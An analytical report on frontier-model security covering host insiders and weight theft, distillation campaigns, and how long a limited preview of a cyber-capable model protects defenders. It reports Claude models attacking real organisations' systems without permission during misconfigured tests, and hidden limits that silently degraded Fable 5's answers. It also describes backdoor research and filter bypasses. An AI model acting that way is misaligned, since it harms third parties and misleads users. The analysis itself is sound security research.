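Confidential computing is a strong defence against remote intruders and ordinary administrators, but a much weaker one against a host that decides to steal the weights, because most people with physical access to a cloud server are the host's own staff. It isn't clear from public statements how far Anthropic's hosts use it for Mythos.

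### Do a host's employees count as insiders?

In November 2025, Habryka posted about whether Anthropic had promised to stop such a host. Anthropic said in its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time that the ASL-3 standard would make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it named corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

Habryka argued that this must include espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which held Anthropic's weights in many of their ordinary data centres. With a senior executive's support, such a team could alter access logs or redirect a new machine's traffic, and would then have almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights. He thought a competent team could extract them without much difficulty, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

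The policy had an exception for "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic had widened the exception to cover all such insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The dispute was mainly about whether a host's employees count as insiders. Habryka and the people he consulted had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access. He estimated that including the hosts' employees would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000.

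Two people from Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky said the May change had put the threat Habryka described outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, and said his main worry at that level of AI ability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

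Karnofsky later narrowed his position, saying he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. He couldn't explain why the policy referred to systems instead. On his reading, the standard covers a technician at a host who can touch the machine but has no permission to see the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but said the assessment wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details.

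Habryka has the better reading of the policy. It also required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would make little sense if everyone working there were exempt. His claim that a host could extract the weights is less certain, since he hadn't tested any data centre's defences and relied on the long record of successful attacks by people with physical access. TEE.fail, published a few weeks earlier, supports this claim for Intel and AMD processors, but doesn't show that the same attack would work on every system that runs Claude.

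The two sides also disagreed about motive. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught would harm Microsoft far more than the theft could benefit it, and that executives could go to prison.

Habryka answered with a hypothetical case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights makes Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft pays only if getting caught would cost less than 30% of the company's value. Habryka cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as proof that large companies sometimes take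 such risks. But his calculation leaves out the executives' own risk of prison, which is a strong reason for them to refuse, however much shareholders might gain.

A theft ordered by an executive therefore seems unlikely. A hacked or bribed employee at a host is a more realistic danger, and the exception for insiders matters there too. Another commenter on the post pointed out that criminal groups typically break in by taking over an insider's account. The policy did cover organised crime, but a developer can't be well protected against it if it is poorly protected against anyone using an insider's access.

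Habryka wasn't sure that better security would be good for the world. If rivals can steal a model, companies have less reason to race to build it, and a foreign government worried about a secret model could at least inspect a stolen copy. He called theft a terrible substitute for proper auditing. It is an especially poor one for Mythos, since a criminal group might steal the model to use it rather than inspect it.

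### What the 2026 policies require

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the version effective from 8 July commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. Its table of commitments mentions "a number of noteworthy security controls" but doesn't list the attackers they should stop, so it doesn't settle whether cloud staff count as insiders. Karnofsky had said he would argue for a clarification or revision.

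The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace rare experts in developing new biological weapons or automate the work of large research teams. For models that could automate research, developers should also be able to stop malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

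Under the recommendations for automated research, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to protect their weights from each other. Google might one day qualify, but no such regime exists yet. The accord that Google and Anthropic signed in September is voluntary, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed it.

None of the thresholds in Anthropic's table concerns hacking, so the skills that led the company to restrict Mythos don't by themselves trigger the table's requirements for stronger weight security.

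Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High for cybersecurity needs security controls that meet a set standard before release. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. If that rule still applied when OpenAI released Astra with a Critical rating, the company should have had a standard for Critical models in place by then.

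As written, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's for a model whose main danger is hacking. But OpenAI also offers Astra through Azure and Bedrock, so the standard protects the weights only if every host that holds a copy also meets it.

### Known thefts

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading language model's weights, but smaller companies have had models stolen. In October 2022, hackers broke into the systems of NovelAI, an American startup, and its image-generation models soon spread across file-sharing networks.

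Anthropic reported in August 2026 that nobody had taken weights in the April leak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's findings about what is evidently the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which wouldn't normally give access to the weights. The route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of an outside tip.

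In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. He had copied them over about a year while working at the company. The files didn't include model weights, but the case shows that an employee of a major cloud company can take valuable material for months without being stopped.

Other thefts may have gone unnoticed or unreported. Copying weights leaves the original files in place and the model running normally, and an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep its copy secret. Unless the developer or host finds traces in its logs, it may never learn that a copy exists.

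## How capabilities leak through the model's answers

A rival that can't steal a model's weights may still be able to distill the model by buying its answers and training another model on them. In 2026 Anthropic accused five Chinese developers of distilling Claude or trying to.

### From prompts to a new model

In distillation, a "teacher" model supplies the answers and a "student" model learns from them. Suppose a developer wants its student to get better at repairing software. The work has four steps:

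1. The developer chooses prompts, perhaps 100,000 bug reports with the faulty code attached. These largely determine which skills the student can learn.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and collects the answers. It can run each proposed repair and discard those that fail.
3. It trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. At each point in an answer, the student estimates how likely every possible next word fragment is. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's fragment more likely.
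4. It tests the student on bugs it hasn't seen and compares the score with the one from before training.

The third step reduces a number called the loss. For one fragment, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the fragment the teacher wrote. If training raises p from 5% to 50%, the loss falls from about 3.0 to about 0.7. A developer distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other possible fragments, but an outside customer often sees only the text.

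A teacher can also grade a student's attempts, or write practice tasks for it to learn from by trial and error.

Much distillation is ordinary business. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, gives two examples in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Google distills its large Gemini models to make the cheaper Flash versions, and academics often distill commercial models for research. The American developers object when someone uses their models' answers to build a competing product, which breaches their terms of service.

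### What the student learns

Distillation can preserve a lot of general ability. According to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*, researchers at Hugging Face made a language model in 2019 that was 40% smaller than its teacher, Google's BERT, but kept 97% of its performance. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, developers distilled it into models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest were the size of the largest GPT-2 but could do useful work.

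Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that a developer gains most for skills where it has no full training process of its own, because even a quickly collected set of answers can then improve its model enormously.

Some traits pass to the student through data that seems unrelated to them. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes students that trained on number sequences written by a teacher and picked up behaviour related to the teacher's benchmark knowledge. Some teachers in the same experiments had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made them refuse almost every time a certain trigger appeared. Students trained on these teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on their probabilities inherited considerably more.

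A student model can also acquire unsafe behavior from its teacher. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested this with teachers that had an unsafe bias, such as a tendency to delete things. When teacher and student both had 8 billion parameters, the students' deletion rate was 35.5%, compared with a baseline of 1.2%, though it ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. When both had 32 billion, the rate was 22.8%, compared with a baseline of 6.6%. When they differed in size, the rate rose by 13 to 15 percentage points. A rival's student would usually differ from Claude in more than size, so it might acquire even less of the bias.

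A student model can score well without having copied the teacher's other qualities. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can change a model's fairness and social biases in ways that standard performance tests miss.

These results support the developers' warning that a distilled model may have the teacher's skills without its safeguards. Classifiers run separately from the model, so distillation can't copy them. Refusals trained into the teacher are also unlikely to carry over if the student learns only from requests that the teacher answered. The backdoor experiment is only a rough guide, because refusing in response to an artificial trigger is a narrower behavior than refusing dangerous requests in general.

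### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, by Anthropic's account |
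|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools by AI agents |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

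Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through services that resell access. These services spread their traffic over many accounts on Anthropic's API and on other companies' clouds. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

In June, Anthropic said Alibaba had carried out the largest such campaign yet, with 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts, Techzine reported. In October, Anthropic accused Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, of trying to distill Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model.

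OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after R1's success. By April 2026, OpenAI had described the problem in a letter to a House committee on competition with China, and Google had covered it in a threat report. Toner considered Anthropic's account the most detailed of the three.

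### What outsiders could verify

AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not commented publicly and that no independent investigator had verified the evidence. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, but it didn't name those companies. The records that would settle the matter are on Anthropic's servers. A company testing Claude on a large scale for harmless reasons could produce some of the same patterns.

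Toner thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but couldn't tell from public information how much it helped them. Anthropic claims the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and says they have innovative scientists and engineers. She also stresses that distillation can't copy a whole model, because it is only one part of training and the developer still needs chips, expertise and other data.

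Toner's view is the safer one. A count of exchanges measures how much text someone collected, not how much their model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the student model both with and without Claude's answers, which only its developer could readily do. Anthropic also has an interest in the larger claim, because it uses distillation to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

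### What a limited preview changes

Campaigns like these depend on large numbers of accounts that are easy to replace. In a limited preview, the developer has far fewer accounts to watch and knows which organisation is behind each one. A banned customer has to pass vetting again instead of just opening another account.

High volume is also easier to notice. Suppose a security firm has 75 approved users, the most that Anthropic normally allows for Red Team Access, and each sends 100 requests per working day. The firm would need nearly seven years to match MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. If it tried to match them in a month, its traffic would stand out.

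But in 20 working days, the same firm's normal traffic would match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. A small campaign aimed at one skill could therefore go unnoticed in an approved customer's ordinary work. Price wouldn't prevent it either, since 150,000 answers from Mythos 5.2 would cost about $12,000 in output charges if each were 2,000 tokens long.

Someone also has to monitor how customers use the model. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic depends on Amazon to notice a customer who asks thousands of similar questions. The advantage of having few accounts shrinks as trusted access programs grow, and Anthropic's has grown since April.

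### The public twin

Vetting protects only the answers that the public can't get. Since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a rival can distill Fable, the public version, in every area its safeguards leave open, such as ordinary programming, mathematics and office work.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

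The restricted cyber and biology answers are exposed mainly through approved accounts. Someone who gets past Fable's safeguards or into a vendor environment could also collect some. But collecting enough answers to train a model takes much longer than getting a few, so the developer has more time to notice.

Skills in blocked areas may also leak through answers in open ones. If Mythos's hacking skill follows from its general programming ability, as Anthropic says, a student that learns programming from Fable may become somewhat better at hacking without seeing an exploit. It's unclear how large this effect would be.

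Cyber skills may have leaked into GLM-5.3 from other models. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, though the claim isn't specifically about Fable. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable model with downloadable weights so far, which supports the claim that it is dangerous but doesn't establish where its skills came from.

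Anthropic can avoid leaking an ability by not training it into the model. With version 5.2, it limited improvements in certain AI research skills, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. It did this to avoid speeding up AI development, but the same method would also prevent distillation of those improvements. The drawback is that nobody gets them, including the most carefully vetted customers.

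### Defences

A single request to analyse data looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic therefore uses software that looks for repetitive requests concentrated on a narrow skill, and for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared payment methods. The company shares what it finds with other developers and cloud hosts, which could help identify a campaign spread across several services.

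Developers also withhold the detailed reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning shows a student model how to solve a hard problem, not just the result. Anthropic calls reasoning transcripts the most valuable data for distillation, and Techzine reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show them in full.

Changing the reasoning instead of hiding it may also work. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting (2026)*, researchers rewrote a teacher model's solutions to maths problems and trained two capable small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on the rewritten versions. Both students performed worse than when trained on the original solutions. Telling the teacher to write obscurely from the start changed student accuracy by at most 3% compared with normal text.

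Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported on 12 October that early evidence suggested new methods had cut how much data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it said illicit distillation was happening on an industrial scale and that the model had its strongest protections yet. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also extended a feature called preserved thinking to all API accounts. The feature stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning.

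The 90% to 99% figure is encouraging, but it is Anthropic's own estimate and can't include campaigns it hasn't detected. It also appears to measure reasoning, because Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction. Distillers can still train on final answers. Even if the reduction applied to whole exchanges, a campaign that would have collected 16 million exchanges could still collect 160,000 to 1.6 million.

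A defence that stops an attacker who can make 10,000 requests might fail against one who can make ten million. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes that anyone judging a defence specify how many requests the attacker can make and how many different prompts they have.

### What legitimate users pay

Anthropic says its new system has a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that means fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, a company whose software sends a million requests a month could have nearly 1,000 blocked. Anthropic also bills persistent abusers for blocked requests, so a customer it mistakes for one could be charged too.

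Hiding the reasoning affects all users, including programmers who can't see where the model went wrong when it gives a bad answer and researchers who have less material for studying how it works. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, because distillers often exploited those accounts.

When Fable 5 launched in June, it sent some distillation-related requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Together with the fallbacks for cyber and biology requests, this made the model hard to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't test it fully. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%.

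Fable 5 also had hidden limits on requests about developing advanced language models, so users couldn't tell whether a poor answer came from the limits or was an ordinary error. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic abandoned the hidden approach after barely two days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026).

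Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic by blocking distillers. Toner warns that a narrow campaign against distillation could make American companies less competitive and divert resources from defending against other threats, such as hacking and dishonest employees. She recommends measures that help against several kinds of misuse, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and helping companies monitor how people use their models.

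## What limiting access does to misuse risk

Limiting access to a model reduces misuse if defenders fix their software before attackers get a comparable model. A model that quickly finds existing software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and a limited preview lets defenders go first. The value of this head start depends on how many flaws they find, how fast they fix them and how long attackers have to wait. There is plenty of published evidence on the flaws Mythos has found, but the evidence on fixes is patchy and there is little on attackers.

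### A simple model of the head start

Suppose defenders learn about a set of flaws on the day a preview opens and fix half of the remaining flaws every h days. After t days, they have fixed a fraction 1 − 2^(−t/h) of the flaws.

If h is 60 days, a 30-day head start lets defenders fix about 29% of the flaws, and a 180-day one about 88%. They fix flaws fastest in the first weeks, because every 60 days they fix half of those that remain.

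If access leaks to a hostile group, defenders lose their head start against that group. If the group gets in on the first day, as the people who used Mythos Preview in April reportedly did, t is zero and defenders have fixed nothing. Cutting the group off after two weeks helps less than it seems to, because the group keeps the flaws it has already found. With h at 60 days, about 85% of them would still be open at that point. Other attackers still have to wait, unless the group sells or shares what it knows. Weight theft has the same effect permanently, and distillation can shorten the wait for everyone who gets the distilled copy.

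The formula is too optimistic in two respects. It assumes that defenders find every flaw on the first day. If they instead find flaws at a steady rate over 180 days, they have had only weeks to fix many of them when the head start ends, and the share fixed falls from 88% to about 58%. The formula also counts only flaws that defenders know about. If they have found half of the flaws that attackers could find, fixing 58% of the known flaws closes only 29% of the total.

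### How many flaws defenders found

On 22 May, about six weeks into the preview, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

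In October, Anthropic said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and its own scanning of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October, CNA reported. Those counts cover all severities. At least 33,000 vulnerabilities had been rated high or critical by October, which is the figure comparable with the 10,000 from May.

The 129,000 comes from a survey, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations supplied data. They reported an average of about 3,900 flaws each. The organisations counted their own finds, and two that use the same software library could both report the same flaw.

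Anthropic says the true impact is probably at least five times higher, because the survey leaves out most partners. If the program had about 200 partners, the 167 outside the survey would need to have found about 3,100 flaws each. That seems high, because about 150 of the partners were only announced in June and had to meet security requirements before they could start. Partners that found a lot may also have been keener to answer. The survey is fairly good evidence that partners found more than 100,000 flaws, but poor evidence that they found more than 600,000.

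Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's work on open-source software. By May, outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

The developers who maintain the software judge the findings to be less serious than the model does. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. In May, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had reported as confirmed and were left with one, of low severity.

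In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws and that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. If he is right about the model, the preview gave defenders little that attackers couldn't already buy.

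Anthropic makes a narrower claim than the one Schneier attacks. It accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. Outside evidence supports the part about exploits. XBOW, a security company, called the model a "significant step up" on its test of attacks against websites. Mythos Preview also came first on two academic tests of exploit writing, though Anthropic had helped fund or support their development. It is easier to justify restricting a model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them, because maintainers can fix most flaws without a working exploit.

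### How fast maintainers fix them

Fixes to open-source software are public, so this is where outsiders can best estimate h. A dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains tracks each flaw from discovery to repair. On 22 May it showed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities and 97 patches, according to a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The totals for 2 November were much higher, but most of the reported flaws were still open:

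| Stage, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 6% of reported flaws by May and 12% by November. These percentages understate how fast maintainers work, because many reports were new on both dates. The reports sent by 22 May give a fairer test, because they were at least 164 days old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. In the model, that implies an h of about 230 days or more.

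The true figure could be lower. By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked bug reports at their request, and some of those were probably wrong and need no patch. The figure also misses some repairs, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, an h of 60 days looks optimistic for open-source software.

Anthropic's May update gives a much shorter time, an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. This average probably includes only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. It would leave out the 455 still waiting, so it's a good guide to how long a repair takes once someone starts on it, but a poor one to how long a flaw stays open.

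VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted even fewer fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 and called the result a "staggering failure". By its count, Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November.

Both counts come from Anthropic's records. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of findings marked "fixed" in the detailed ledger, while 629 also includes patches that maintainers released without replying to the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many findings have been fixed, but it is still small compared with the number of reports. VulnCheck's comparison over time is less reliable than it looks, because by its own account Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches.

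Human capacity limits how quickly flaws found by the models are reported. Six security firms check findings for Anthropic, which says they have confirmed many bugs that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. The dashboard shows 6,009 confirmed findings but only 1,862 reported after outside review. Some of the difference is duplicates, but Anthropic may know about thousands of flaws that the people who could fix them don't know about. The head start from limited access is passing without anyone working to fix these flaws.

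Sending reports faster moves the work to maintainers, many of them volunteers, and in May some asked Anthropic to slow down. By October, when it launched a scanner that maintainers can use themselves, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 such reports that curl had published by November, its maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess.

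Checking reports carefully before sending them seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it reported in 15 projects. He is describing his own service, and those projects may be unusually responsive, but 80% is far higher than Anthropic's 12%.

Companies can also patch faster when they own the code, because they employ the people who make the repairs and don't have to rely on volunteers to read their reports. Customers of Claude Security used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

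The partners' overall record is harder to judge because outsiders can't see most of the flaws that companies fix in their own products. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches by October. That number is 7% of the roughly 135,000 flaws, but one patch can repair many flaws. If every patch repaired exactly one serious flaw, the partners and maintainers would have fixed about 28% of the serious ones. Estimating h for the partners would require Anthropic to publish the dates on which the partners found and fixed each flaw, which it could do without naming the products.

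### When attackers catch up

In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that many rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027, or roughly 240 to 420 days after the preview opened.

Test results suggested a much shorter wait. The UK AI Security Institute measures how often models complete a simulated attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same in May. The Decoder also wrote that GPT-5.5 probably had similar cyber skills.

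Ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equal. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve both of the Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, so GPT-5.5 had matched it on one but not necessarily the other. Still, the results make it hard to argue that Mythos was many months ahead on this kind of task.

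GPT-5.5 was on sale to the public, but attackers had to get past OpenAI's safeguards, whereas the classifiers applied to approved Mythos users only monitored them. GPT-5.5's release therefore most shortened the head start over attackers who were good at disguising their requests.

Models with downloadable weights have no such barrier. The Institute found that two leading downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could have downloaded a similar model between early August and early November 2026. This estimate is based on only a few models and tests, and the delay may differ for the hardest exploits. In the autumn, a US government centre rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable downloadable model so far. That fits the timing, but the rating doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview.

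The table puts these dates into the model, with h at 60 days and at the 230 days suggested by the open-source record.

| Event that ends the head start | Days after 7 April | Share fixed if h = 60 | Share fixed if h = 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model performs similarly, with safeguards | 30 | 29% | 9% |
| A downloadable model catches up after 4 months | 120 | 75% | 30% |
| A downloadable model catches up after 7 months | 210 | 91% | 47% |
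| Many companies catch up, early end of Anthropic's estimate | 240 | 94% | 51% |
| Many companies catch up, late end of Anthropic's estimate | 420 | 99% | 72% |

The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the head start. Defenders with an h of 60 days fix about as much in 30 days as those with an h of 230 days fix in 120. Anthropic could help its partners repair faster, for example by paying for more reviewers, but it could not control when OpenAI or a Chinese developer released its next model.

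The length of the head start that the preview gave defenders depends on the attacker. A state agency might have had a comparable private model before April, in which case defenders got no head start against it. A criminal with little skill might still struggle to use a downloadable model in December. The head start was probably longest against low-skilled criminals, who are also the most numerous attackers.

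### Patches that reveal flaws

Releasing a patch can help attackers before users install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then write an exploit for computers that still run the old version. This used to take a specialist days or weeks, and Anthropic warns that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost.

To limit this risk, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch becomes available before publishing full technical details, under its disclosure rules, so that users can update first. In open-source software, the changed code is public from the start, so attackers can still study it for clues to the flaw during the delay.

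A flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, shows why users need the time. It let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so host a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have released a fix, but each manufacturer still has to add it to its own products and get it onto devices that customers may never update.

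The model can also include the time users take to install patches. Suppose maintainers have an h of 60 days, and half of the users still without a patch install it every 30 days. On average, the share of users protected from a given flaw after t days is 1 − 2 × 2^(−t/60) + 2^(−t/30). After 30 days this is about 9%, compared with 29% if everyone installed patches immediately. After 180 days it is 77%, compared with 88%.

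Attackers can also use less capable models for this, because a patch shows where the flaw is and they don't have to discover it themselves. A sudden increase in patches, like the one from Palo Alto Networks, makes customers safer once they install them, but it also gives attackers more clues and IT departments more updates to test. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* reports that Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular advised organisations to list all the software they depend on before the next wave of updates.

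The overload can make flaws public before anyone has fixed them. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. This is a reasonable way for a small team to share the work, but attackers can read the posts too.

### What the absence of known misuse proves

VulnCheck has looked for signs that attackers are using flaws of the kind Mythos finds. By 9 November it had linked 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. It concluded that the evidence doesn't match Anthropic's warnings of danger.

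That conclusion is too strong. The 442 flaws are ones that Anthropic found and maintainers made public, in most cases so that people could fix them. The figure of two is compatible with restriction working, but also with Mythos never having been very dangerous, because attackers should have exploited few of these flaws in either case. It also doesn't include flaws that an attacker found and kept secret.

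The timing of the two known attacks also affects what they show about limiting access. One of the flaws was in Ghost, a publishing program, and let a stranger read its database without logging in. If attackers exploited it only after the patch was released, the attack is evidence that users were slow to update. If attackers exploited it before the patch, they must have found it independently, and keeping Mythos from them didn't protect Ghost's users.

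Rediscovery is common enough to matter. Anthropic has marked about 1,650 of the 7,349 findings in its public ledger as duplicates. Claude may have found some of these bugs twice, but others were already known to someone else. VulnCheck points to a flaw in OpenSSL, another cryptography library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. An attacker could have found the flaw the same way.

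A lack of publicly known attacks by unapproved groups using Mythos would also prove little. An exploit contains no record of which model helped write it. Skilled attackers avoid attention, and victims often discover a break-in months later or never. Anthropic apparently missed the April leak for two weeks, and it couldn't see customers' prompts on Bedrock.

The lack of known cases of misuse is good evidence against dozens of attacks using Mythos, but not against a few. If each case had a 20% chance of becoming public and being traced to Mythos, there would be about a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of three separate cases would be publicly linked to it. Even a few attacks could cause serious harm if one of the targets were a power grid.

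The same difficulty applies to models on general sale and downloadable ones. A developer can look for attackers among its own customers, but nobody can monitor what people do with a downloaded model. So it is hard to tell how much attackers used comparable models in 2026, or whether keeping Mythos from them changed what they did. Investigators would need to recover the attackers' tools or prompts, as police sometimes do when they seize a computer.

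### Honest customers and badly configured tests

Vetting customers doesn't help when the model does something an honest customer never intended. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some of which dated back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

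In tests like these, a partner asks a model to attack practice targets in an environment that is supposed to keep the model away from everything else. If the partner misconfigures the environment, the model may be able to reach real systems, and a model that is good at looking for ways in may go on to attack them without permission. This can happen even if the partner passed every identity check, logged in with a hardware key and had an excellent reason to run the test.

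These incidents also show a drawback of developers loosening the classifiers for vetted testers. An honest mistake by a tester can then do more damage, and the harm can fall on an organisation that has no connection with the developer or the tester.

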